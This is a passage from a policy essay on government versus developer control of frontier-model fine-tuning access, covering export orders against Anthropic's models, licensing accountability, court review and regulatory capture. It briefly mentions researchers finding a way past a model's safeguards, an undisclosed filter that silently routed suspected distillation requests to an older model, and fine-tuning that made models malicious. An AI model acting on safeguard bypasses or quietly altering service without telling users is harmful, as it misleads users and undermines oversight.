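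The government did not treat the two companies equally, though. OpenAI received a request and could start serving selected partners, while Anthropic received a legal order and lost every customer of both models. Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not, which may explain some of the difference. The Center for American Progress suspects that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. If so, the GPT-5.6 delay is weak evidence that the earlier order was not political.

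Much of what went wrong was due to haste. The order barring foreigners came three days after the models' release and took effect immediately, on a Friday evening. The voluntary procedure set up by the executive order was ten days old, and its framework had not yet been written. Officials may not have realised that the ban would cut off Americans as well.

The order barred only foreigners, although the way past Fable 5's safeguards, if dangerous, would also be dangerous in the hands of an American criminal. A lack of suitable law explains this. Officials in a hurry seem to have used export law, which deals with foreign countries and foreign nationals, because the United States has no clear public process for restricting a model for everybody. The Atlantic Council adds that export controls normally target a particular use, such as developing a weapon, and are a poor way to take a whole service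 offline.

Officials also had a real reason to worry. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so officials who heard of one way past those safeguards could reasonably fear that there was a broader one. But their concern should have shrunk once it became clear that much weaker models could do what the Amazon researchers had shown. Checking this could have taken hours rather than weeks.

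The most likely explanation for the June order is therefore that officials had a genuine fear, checked it badly, and acted on it in a hurry using the wrong law. Hostility between the government and Anthropic may have made them less patient. This is a judgement about probabilities made without the government's own records, and a court with access to them could reach a different one.

Customers' larger worry is that officials will favour some applicants over others. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. Neither it nor The Next Web names a real organisation that the government refused for political reasons, but this is only mildly reassuring because the criteria and much of the process are secret. A refused company might not learn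 whether the government or the developer had rejected it, or why.

### Chip licences for a share of revenue

Exports of AI chips provide clearer evidence of bargaining. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

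Giving the US government 15% of the revenue did nothing to keep the chips out of Chinese supercomputers, so there was no security reason for the charge, whether or not the sales were safe. Officials argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which could justify granting the licences but not charging for them. Critics also pointed out that American law forbids fees for export licence applications and that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

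The published terms for restoring Fable 5 look much more like safety conditions than a price. They cover testing, reporting and better safeguards, and none mentions a share of revenue. The computing power that Anthropic promised is worth money, but it is for testing and research. Still, the Commerce Department handles both chip licences and the export controls it used against Anthropic. The government could put a price on a licence to fine-tune in the same way, unless the law that created the licence fixed the fee and the grounds for refusal.

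### Users abroad

The European Union got an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days. Cyber defenders in allied countries and foreign staff at American companies also lost access. When Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, only American organisations could use it, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to add international partners. Chatham House argues that shutting out allies and their AI safety institutes leaves everyone, including the United States, less prepared for a shared emergency such as an AI-enabled financial crash.

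RUSI expects other countries to respond by building their own models or relying more on open-weight ones. A group of British companies, including the defence contractor BAE Systems, has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some of these efforts began before the June order, so the order added to an existing trend.

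The order would have given a hospital in Lyon a good reason to fine-tune an open-weight model, even a weaker one, because no American official can switch off a copy on the hospital's own machines. If many foreign customers reasoned this way, American developers would lose business and the US government would no longer see what those customers were doing. A foreign applicant also has little influence over an American licensing authority, whereas an American developer wants the applicant's business.

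### When developers refuse customers

Supporters of public control reply that developers also turn customers away for political or commercial reasons. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons was a political judgement, even if many people agree with it. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are mostly Chinese-owned, wherever they are based, and cited national security as a reason.

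Commercial rivalry was the reason in another case. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding-tool company. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Developers' rules for selected partners can also be unclear. RUSI reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have received.

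The reply is fair, since developers don't always base access decisions on neutral safety tests either. But Windsurf could still get Claude through other suppliers and offer its users models from Anthropic's competitors. On 26 June 2026, by contrast, the general public could use neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6, in both cases because of the government. The harm was limited because people could still use older models, but anyone who needed one company's newest model could not switch to the other's.

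### What would carry over to fine-tuning

The order of 12 June suspended "all access" by foreign nationals, so a similar order would block hosted fine-tuning as well as ordinary use. The abandoned 2025 rule on exporting weights was narrower and would have left hosted fine-tuning largely unrestricted. Anthropic did not publicly offer fine-tuning of either model, so probably few if any customers lost tuned models in the shutdown.

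A customer with a tuned model would have more to lose than one with an ordinary model, who can often switch to a competitor's within days. The changes made by fine-tuning work only with the model they were trained on, so a hospital whose tuned model disappeared would keep its discharge letters but have to train and test a new model. Even a 19-day shutdown might force it to start over if its doctors relied on the old model every day.

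The nationality rule would also be hard to follow. In its advice on the June order, Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to control indirect use by foreign employees and contractors, including through internal tools that automatically send requests to a restricted model. A bank that had built its tuned model into its software would have to find every place where a foreign employee could trigger the model. It might also have to keep foreign engineers off the team that prepares the training data and tests the tuned model.

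Executive Order 14409 does not mention fine-tuning. If the NSA decides that a model falls below the classified threshold and a security company then fine-tunes it to find software flaws, the tuned version might exceed the threshold. The order does not specify whether anyone should test it again, and the company could not check because the threshold is secret. The partner lists would be easier to extend to fine-tuning. A government that already approves which organisations may use a model could ask the developer to mark which of them may also fine-tune it, without needing a new institution.

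The Pentagon could try to use the reasoning behind the supply chain label against a company that had only fine-tuned someone else's model. The appeals court panel thought it mattered that Anthropic had trained the model and could influence its behavior through updates. A contractor that fine-tunes a model for the military also influences its behavior, and could build in refusals of its own. The panel was considering only the original developer, but the law it applied covers "any person".

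## Whether public control makes access decisions more accountable

Supporters of licensing expect a public authority to answer for its decisions in a way that a company doesn't. The events of June and July 2026 cast doubt on this, because officials controlled access to several models without publishing their criteria. Accountability means having to give reasons for a decision and face correction if it was wrong, which is different from legitimacy, the right to decide for other people. An elected government that keeps a secret list of approved customers has some claim to legitimacy but little accountability. An unelected company is accountable to its applicants if it explains its refusals and lets an outside panel overturn them.

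### Who has the right to decide

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the political philosopher Seth Lazar asks whether those who hold power over others use it for good ends, whether they use it in the right way (which he calls "legitimacy"), and whether they are the right people to hold it (which he calls "authority"). He applies these questions to companies as well as states. He thinks that when the stakes are high and the power amounts to governing, meaning setting and enforcing the rules by which an institution works, the right to hold it must come from democratic authorisation.

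Some philosophers disagree, holding that using power wisely is enough to justify having it. On their view, if a developer chose applicants better than any official could, it would need no further mandate. Lazar rejects this, but he accepts looser standards when little is at stake. A developer that refuses to tune a model on a restaurant's menus is like a shop turning away a customer. Deciding who may train a model to break into banking software is closer to governing, because the risk falls on people other than the developer and its customer.

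AI companies often say they are "democratising AI". Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found four meanings of the phrase: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing its profits, and giving the people it affects influence over how society governs it. Opening fine-tuning to more customers would democratise development. But Seger and colleagues put governance first, because they think wider access is good only if the people affected would want it. An AI tool for discovering drugs directly helps a small circle of researchers, and someone could also use it to find new toxins, so the public might reasonably choose to license a few users and share the resulting medicines widely. For such a decision to be legitimate, they argue, people must accept that the process was fair and well considered, but they need not all agree with the outcome.

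This argument supports public authority over the rules more strongly than public authority over each application. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, think democratic governance is particularly valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole. Those decisions include whether anyone at all may fine-tune a model that finds software flaws, but not whether one hospital's paperwork is in order.

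The public authority could be a citizens' assembly instead of a government department. Seger and colleagues describe assemblies of randomly selected citizens who hear from experts before making recommendations. Such an assembly could decide how much risk to accept and leave officials or certifiers to apply its decision. Seger and colleagues think random selection gives an assembly a stronger claim to speak for the public than an open consultation, where people choose whether to take part. Existing agencies need less setting up, but political disputes can delay their work, and their democratic mandate doesn't extend beyond their own country.

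Secrecy can undermine legitimacy as well as accountability. Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of their names. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up litter, the passer-by can't tell whether the constable has the right to give that order. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority, because people can't authorise power they have no means of checking. The government's unpublished choice of trusted partners has a similar weakness. Voters elected the president whose officials help make it, but they can't find out how those officials use their power.

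### Five tests of accountability

In August 2026 the AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy published *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, about the secret review framework. Her questions and other critics' proposals together suggest five tests of accountability: published criteria, a time limit, stated reasons, independent review and a decision-maker who can be removed. The critics were writing about releasing and using models, so some of the tests need adjusting for fine-tuning.

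If the criteria were published, applicants would know in advance what they have to show. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations had access under the government's process, with no published rules on eligibility. National security doesn't require this much secrecy. For decades, the American government published which encryption key lengths its export rules covered but kept its methods of assessment classified. The Atlantic Council also wants a published line between a flaw the developer can patch and a national security emergency. Criteria for fine-tuning would need to cover the applicant, the purpose and the training data.

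Time limits stop officials from blocking applications by leaving them unanswered. De Mooy would set a maximum review period, after which a model could be released unless the government invoked a specific legal power. The Atlantic Council would have emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government renewed them with new evidence. Automatic approval is harder to defend for customers seeking to fine-tune a model, since nobody should get permission to tune a cyber model just because a review was late. An overdue application could instead go straight to an independent reviewer.

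De Mooy asks for restrictions to include a written explanation of the evidence and the standard applied, with narrow redactions for national security, and a statement of how the restriction can be lifted. The Atlantic Council would require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the government could order a company to suspend public access to a model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours.

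The critics differ on who should conduct the independent review. De Mooy proposes an appeal to another government authority, while the Center for American Progress wants access to the courts and possibly a power for Congress to override restrictions. That override would be hard to use because, under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

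The Atlantic Council also proposes dividing the work before any appeal between two offices. CAISI would test the model and assess the danger, and the bureau that enforces export controls could act only on CAISI's written finding. Both belong to the Commerce Department, so the division would do little to restrain a commerce secretary who had already made up his mind.

The last test comes from Lazar, who thinks the public must ultimately be able to replace people who use power badly. This can conflict with independent review. An official whom the president can dismiss at any time answers to voters through the president, but is also easier for the president to pressure. Fixed terms, with dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, would be a compromise. De Mooy suggests that if officials repeatedly failed to report on their work, their whole programme would lose its authority unless Congress renewed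 it.

### A hospital research group is refused

Suppose a developer sells fine-tuning of its frontier model, which no developer yet does publicly. A research group at an American teaching hospital asks to fine-tune the model on its records of drug-resistant infections, to predict which patients need isolating. Data on how bacteria resist drugs could also interest someone who wanted to build a weapon, and the group's request is refused.

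**Developer discretion.** The group would probably know whether it had been eligible to apply, but might never learn why its application failed. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to AI, six of them run by frontier developers. Nine stated at least one eligibility condition. Six did not say how long access lasted, and between five and seven, depending on how Lavinda coded the terms, left unclear who was liable for its use. These programmes offer subscriptions, credits and computing time rather than fine-tuning, and Lavinda did not study refusals.

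The group could ask the developer to reconsider, apply to a competitor or complain in public. It would rarely have a case in court, because American companies may generally choose their customers as long as they don't break discrimination or competition law.

Even a developer's approval might not be enough, because an applicant's own institution can also leave a request unanswered. A developer had awarded Lavinda a workspace for 25 people, and she asked her university's technology office whether her students could use it. Eighteen days later, she had received only an automated ticket. This is a single case, reported by Lavinda herself.

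The group would have the most rights under statutory licensing. Federal law normally requires an agency that denies a written application to notify the applicant promptly and briefly state the grounds. The group could use any appeal that the licensing law provided, then go to a federal court. If it won, the court would usually send the application back to the agency for a new decision instead of granting the licence itself. If the refusal rested on classified evidence, a judge might see that evidence while the group did not.

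If the government kept an informal list, the group might not learn whether the government or the developer had refused it, or why, as with the trusted-partner lists. Officials could respond to a lawsuit by saying that the developer chose its own customers, and the developer could respond to a complaint by blaming the government. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech, but the group would have to prove that officials had coerced the developer and that they had done so because of the group's speech.

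An independent certifier would tell the group which requirement it had failed, and the group could fix the problem and reapply. If the group disagreed, it could appeal to a review panel, if the scheme had one, or complain to the standards body, which could disqualify a certifier that kept making mistakes. But the courts would usually treat the dispute as private, so the group would have fewer grounds to challenge the decision than if an agency had made it.

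The Federation of American Scientists' plan suggests a way around this. Independent centres would assess models, but federal agencies would still give final authorisation, much as they do for cloud services. If an agency also made the final decision on applicants, the hospital could get a specialist's detailed report and still have a public decision to challenge in court.

### When American courts can review a refusal

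The rights that come with a statutory licence depend mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Mark and Scher explain this test using a 1983 Supreme Court case on car safety. An agency fails if it relies on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. An office that refused the hospital because the hospital's director had criticised the president would fail on the first ground. One that refused it for poor data security, when the office's own inspector had found the security adequate, would fail on the last.

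The Act also gives the public a say in the criteria. An agency must normally publish a draft of a new rule, take comments and respond to them. But the Act makes exceptions for military and foreign affairs functions and for emergencies, and Mark and Scher think AI licensing rules might qualify. If they did, an agency could set the criteria without consulting hospitals, although hospitals could still challenge the result.

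Officials also need legal authority to refuse an applicant. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance, and in 2024 it told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. An agency that used an old statute to license customers could therefore be challenged in court. One statute it might use is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct supplies towards national defence. Mark and Scher say a generous reading might let the government make cloud companies turn away customers it hadn't vetted. They consider this a poor use of the Act because it exists to secure supplies, not to restrict access to them.

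Export controls are much harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the duties to take public comments and give reasons for a denial, and from ordinary court review. A company or applicant can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or plainly exceeds the law, but such cases are harder to win. Commerce Department rules allow administrative appeals of many decisions, but these go to the head of the bureau that made the decision.

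The hospital's rights could depend on which law an official chose. A judge could examine the office's evidence if it refused the group under an ordinary licensing statute, but probably not if it used export law because one of the researchers was Canadian, even if the worry about infection data was the same. Congress could prevent this by making the licensing statute the only route for such refusals.

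### The free speech arguments

A court could also strike down a licensing requirement under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Opponents of licensing can cite the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. The government treated the program as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Bernstein argued that this stopped him from teaching and publishing his work. A federal court agreed that code could be speech, but the case never produced a ruling that binds other courts.

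Mark and Scher set out further arguments on this side. A language model exists to produce text, so it may be impossible to regulate how it works without regulating expression. The First Amendment also protects people's right to receive speech, including foreign propaganda, so it may not matter that the speaker is a machine. Finally, safety training can have side effects on what a model says about unrelated subjects. For example, researchers found that fine-tuning models to write insecure code sometimes made them malicious in other conversations.

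Mark and Scher nevertheless expect a carefully written licence to survive a free-speech challenge. They compare a model's weights to machine-readable code, which people use to instruct computers, not to discuss ideas with one another. Courts have also upheld restrictions on software based on what it does, including code that helps people make untraceable guns. Even if a court found that a licence restricted speech because of its content, the government could defend it by showing that it had a compelling reason and that the rule was narrowly drawn. In 2010 the Supreme Court accepted such a defence of a law that barred a charity from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution. The government didn't have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States.

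By analogy, a licence aimed at preventing biological weapons has a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge. Mark and Scher are less confident about one aimed at preventing AI from escaping human control, a risk some judges may find too speculative. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI, so he has a reason to hope that licences are lawful. But the paper covers the opposing arguments at length. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output is speech.

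The hospital may have a stronger claim than a bank would, because courts give academic research special protection. But the refusal would only stop the group from retraining a company's model, and the group could still publish its findings. Mark and Scher focus on developers who want to release models, and it is unclear from their reasoning whether a customer has a right to fine-tune one.

Licensing could survive even if the free speech argument succeeded. When a licence restricts protected speech, courts require clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and they make the government justify each refusal. These safeguards cover much of what De Mooy wants, and putting the burden of proof on the government goes beyond it. If the courts decided that fine-tuning had nothing to do with speech, Congress could create a licence that was harder to challenge and gave applicants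 much weaker protection.

### A public register of decisions

Developers could become more accountable without giving up the decision. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies keep a register of their important decisions, such as whether to train or release a model. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still reverse it, and would add the outcome later. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary with the decision-maker's name. Challengers' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could object safely.

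The proposal doesn't cover refused customers, but a developer could easily add them. An entry for the hospital might give the type of applicant, the kind of data, the reason for refusal and the result of any challenge, without naming the hospital. One company could start to do this without a new law or its rivals' agreement, and it would not have to reveal technical secrets.

Outsiders could learn little from a single entry, but a year of entries might reveal a pattern. If a developer cited biosecurity mainly when the applicant competed with its own medical products, journalists and regulators could investigate. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge the most informative figure. The equivalent here would be the share of refusals that the developer reversed on appeal. If a developer never reversed a refusal, either its initial decisions were remarkably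 accurate or its appeals process was not a real review.

Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a register alone doesn't provide accountability, because explanations must be able to lead to consequences. They would add a supervisor with the power to halt certain actions, paid from a fund that all participating companies contribute to, so that no company could dismiss its own critic. The hospital would instead need a reviewer who could overturn a refusal. A contract could create this power, but it would bind only developers that signed it, and a developer could leave when a ruling became expensive.

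Naming the person responsible may also encourage refusals. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by turning away the sickest patients. An employee whose name appears beside an approved infection study has a similar reason for caution, since she would be blamed for a catastrophe but not for preventing a useful study. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the person on whether they followed a sound process, whatever the outcome. Publishing refusals as prominently as approvals would also help.

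There has been no trial of such a register at an AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older mechanisms, from juries to flight recorders, and find that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted alone. But they chose the list themselves, and it is unlikely to include rules that one party adopted and everyone else ignored. They also disclose that three of the four of them work on tools for this kind of decision review.

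A developer that published its criteria, met deadlines, gave reasons and accepted a reviewer's rulings would pass four of the five tests. That would make it more accountable to the hospital than the government is with its informal list, although the public still couldn't remove the developer's executives. The government could close much of the gap by keeping a register of its own. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let governments classify a record's contents but not its existence. Officials could then publish how many organisations they had refused, how long they took to decide and how often they changed their minds, without identifying any model or threat.

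## Whether incumbents would capture the rules

A public register would show how officials applied their criteria, but not who had persuaded them to adopt those criteria. The large AI developers have the most money and expertise to persuade them. Regulatory capture happens when an industry influences a regulator or standard to serve its own interests. Opponents of licensing fear that the leading developers would use the rules to shut out competitors, while many AI policy experts fear that companies would make the rules too weak to be effective.

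### Stigler's theory

In 1971 the economist George Stigler wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. This idea is now usually called "regulatory capture", though Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

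He argued that a politically influential industry would want regulation rather than cash from the government because cash attracts new firms that claim a share, whereas a rule that keeps new firms out protects existing firms' profits. He predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The American aviation regulator, for example, had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

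Companies can win such rules because they are easier to organise than their customers. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who thought that small groups cooperate more easily than large ones. A handful of developers can quickly agree on a position, but the thousands of hospitals, start-ups and laboratories that might one day want to fine-tune a model have no lobby.

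An industry can also use regulation against competitors from outside it. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Stigler found that the limits were stricter in states with shorter average rail journeys, where trucks competed most with trains, even after he accounted for the quality of the roads and the number of trucks on farms. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so could replace the train.

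Other industries could want similar protection from AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, healthcare, finance, law and the media among the interests AI may challenge. A lawyers' association might support strict vetting of anyone who wants to fine-tune a model to draft wills, and call this consumer protection.

Stigler's theory has exceptions. A critic in ProMarket wrote that Stigler "overclaims", and his own evidence includes a rule that favoured small firms. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries got a quota equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest got 3.8%. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of the theory, in which a rule can make people safer and still favour large companies. Large drug companies can afford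 safety trials more easily than small ones, and many smaller banks left the market after the United States tightened its banking rules in 2010.

### Evidence from AI policy

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied how companies influence American AI policy in general, not the fine-tuning of models. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked which outcomes companies wanted and how the companies pursued them.

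Most interviewees thought industry had not captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. They mostly feared weak regulation, or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to limit competition, and two doubted it was happening. One said AI companies had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, which is no longer true of the leading developers. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars. That is a good argument about building frontier models but a poor one about fine-tuning, where the paperwork may cost more than the training.

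Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other route. For instance, companies warn that regulation would help China win an AI race, or publish their own safety policies that become the starting point for the law. If officials based a fine-tuning licence on the checks that developers already run on their customers, developers would have shaped it before any lobbying began.

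Control of information came up in nine interviews. Companies hold back facts about their models and publicise favourable examples. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. A fine-tuning regulator would depend heavily on developers, because they hold most of the records of which tuning jobs went wrong.

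Independent academics could supply some of the missing expertise, but many also have ties to industry, a concern that came up in ten of the interviews. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes a prominent 2024 policy proposal for not making clear that some of its authors had conflicts of interest.

Staff also move between government and companies. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. Interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered in 2024. Some expected more of them once AI rules existed, because the officials who wrote the first rules would have valuable knowledge and contacts.

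One theory of capture is that companies overwhelm officials with technical information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It found little evidence that public comments alone let companies capture regulators. In comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

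Businesses may still have considerable influence. A company that can get a private meeting has less need to cite sources in written comments, and by one count that Wei and colleagues cite, industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited over three times as many legal sources as individual businesses, so companies may leave some of the evidence to them. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research on regulation in general, in which businesses and other wealthy commenters had disproportionate influence on the final rules.

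Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 249 instances of capture tactics in 100 news articles and sorted them into 27 types, such as lobbying and disregarding existing laws. They say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs. It is more useful as a list of tactics to watch for than as evidence of how common they are, because the results also depended on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that researchers had picked out as relevant to capture, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. Moves between government and industry appeared in 24% of the first group and 5% of the second.

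### How capture could affect fine-tuning

No Western government yet requires customers to hold a licence before they fine-tune a model, so the effects of incumbents capturing such a licence can only be predicted. The best-supported prediction is that vetting would cost small applicants proportionately more, as regulation has in medicine and banking. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on work by Neel Guha and colleagues, warns that licensing could disproportionately burden organisations with fewer resources, impede useful safety research and concentrate market power in a few wealthy companies. It finds many of the same problems in registration, disclosure and auditing, so a lighter rule wouldn't necessarily avoid them.

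Suppose an application costs $30,000 in legal advice, security tests and staff time. This adds 1% to the cost for a bank that plans to spend $3 million on a tuned model, but triples the cost for a university group with $15,000 to spend. The group would probably not apply, so it would not appear in any register of refusals.

A developer could do more damage by helping to write the eligibility rules. It might persuade a regulator to require every applicant to have had a dedicated security team for three years. Large companies already meet this requirement, but it would exclude any start-up less than three years old, including one that wanted to tune a model to review contracts and compete with the developer's own legal product. Because the rule sounds prudent, an outsider couldn't easily tell whether the developer had proposed it for safety or to protect its sales.

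Capture could make a licence too hard to get and too lenient on those who hold it. A self-interested developer would want both, because such a licence would keep competitors out and perhaps let the developer decide how closely to monitor tuned models. Someone who looked only for barriers to entry would miss the weak requirements.

### When companies ask for regulation

AI companies have repeatedly asked for rules that would bind them. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, and the company called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. Anthropic endorsed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act before it became law in 2025 and has since drafted a federal bill.

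The cynical reading is that companies want to replace stricter rules with weaker ones or burden their competitors. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, which costs it little and forces others to catch up. The generous reading is that people who build powerful models are worried about them, but can't afford to be much more careful unless their competitors have to be as well. Another interviewee thought some companies sincerely wanted to put public health and safety first.

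OpenAI's record supports some suspicion. In 2022 it urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default, and in 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, arguing that such rules should be federal. According to Birhane and colleagues, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped form a political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. But a company can oppose a state bill because it sincerely wants national rules, and its sincerity should be judged by whether it would support equally strict ones.

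The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. Its draft covers only the largest developers, whereas a developer that wanted to keep out start-ups would write rules that applied to them. But Baker Botts notes that the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic would benefit from following one set of rules, and whether the public would also benefit depends on how strict the state laws are.

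Fine-tuning would provide a clearer test of developers' motives. A developer that supports vetting because it fears dangerous customers should be willing to serve competitors who pass, so one that supports vetting but fights any duty to serve them is probably protecting its market. Comparing a company's private letters to officials with its public statements would also help, since Wei and colleagues report that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private.

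Legislators can act without knowing why a company proposed a rule. A rule that keeps dangerous applicants away from cyber models may be worth having even if the company that proposed it profits. But suspicion of self-interest is a good reason to check whom each clause would exclude.

### Who sits on standards committees

Companies often supply many of the people who write technical standards, partly because the work takes a lot of time and committee members are usually unpaid. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that just over half of the roughly 140 members of JTC 21, the European committee writing standards for the AI Act, came from companies or consultancies. Those standards cover high-risk AI systems, not who may fine-tune a model. The majority also doesn't prove that the standards will favour industry, since engineers from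 rival companies often disagree.

In 2021, when the AI Act was still a draft, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the plan would leave important decisions about people's rights to private standards bodies with little expertise in the subject. They also objected that the European Parliament would have no binding veto over the standards. Their criticism would apply to a fine-tuning standard too, since deciding how much risk to accept is a political choice, as Hadfield and Clark also thought.

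Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed also thought that companies could capture private standards bodies because they have more resources to take part. One suggested that some companies might be deliberately delaying the bodies' work. The Frontier Model Forum would be an especially one-sided author of standards, because its members are the companies that build the models. If it alone wrote a standard for customers, the hospitals, universities and start-ups that had to meet it would have no vote.

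### Developers already have a conflict of interest

Supporters of public control can reply that a developer with full discretion already writes the rules for its own customers, so it doesn't need to capture a regulator. Commercial rivalry can affect access, as when Anthropic cut off Windsurf during OpenAI's reported bid for the company.

Fable 5 is a less obvious example. It had safeguards against distillation, which is training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. A competitor could use distillation to fine-tune a cheap rival. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed suspicious requests to an older model. It told users when it did this for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, but not for distillation. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the distillation safeguard visible on 11 June,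 two days after the model's release. Anthropic may also have had a safety reason for the safeguard, since a copy could gain some of the original's abilities without its safeguards, but users who didn't know about the rule couldn't object to it.

The reply shows that leaving the decision to developers does not remove self-interest. A captured licence could still be worse, because one developer's self-serving rule would then bind its competitors too. Applicants for ordinary fine-tuning would have the most to lose, since they can now choose between several developers.

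### Remedies

Wei and colleagues recommend more public money for technical expertise in government and civil society, and independent funding for universities, think tanks and auditors. Officials would then rely less on developers to explain the risks of fine-tuning. But even an expert can't assess tuning jobs without seeing the records, so the regulator would also need legal power to demand them. Politicians could also cut the budget of a publicly funded office whose findings they disliked.

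Seats for outsiders would matter most at the start. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that the period before anyone had drafted a law was potentially the most important, because it determined how the issue was framed. Tran and colleagues' results suggest that universities and civil society groups would have plenty of evidence to offer. They would need votes and pay for their time as well as invitations, or the companies could outlast them. A committee on fine-tuning could reserve places for a hospital, a university and a start-up with no commercial ties to the developers. Consultation would take longer, which is a real drawback when models change every few months.

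Disclosing contacts with lobbyists is easy but probably a weak safeguard. One interviewee expected publishing lobbyists' meetings to help only slightly, and most interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough. Another recalled dinners that stretched the limits on gifts. A regulator could make disclosure more useful by publishing who proposed each eligibility rule and what evidence they gave. A start-up shut out by the three-year rule could then point out that its competitor had suggested the rule.

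Limits on moving between government and industry are harder to get right. Barring officials from working for a developer for a year or two after they leave government would make it harder for them to trade a favourable rule for a job. But the government needs people who understand frontier models, and many of them work for developers or hope to. A long ban could leave the regulator with less expertise and so more dependent on the companies. Better public salaries would reduce that problem. Ethics offices would also need staff who understand the industry. One interviewee said that many of these offices don't know it well enough to spot conflicts of interest.

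Fee waivers help small applicants most directly, but they cover only part of the cost. The FDA can waive the application fee for a small company's first drug, which saves it millions of dollars, but the company must still pay for its trials. Likewise, a university excused from a $2,000 licensing fee would still have to pay the other $28,000 for lawyers and security tests. A regulator could save it more by offering standard forms and free security checks, or by letting several universities share one approved facility. The regulator could also drop most of the checks for models that can do little harm.

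## Whether regulators and standards bodies can decide fast enough

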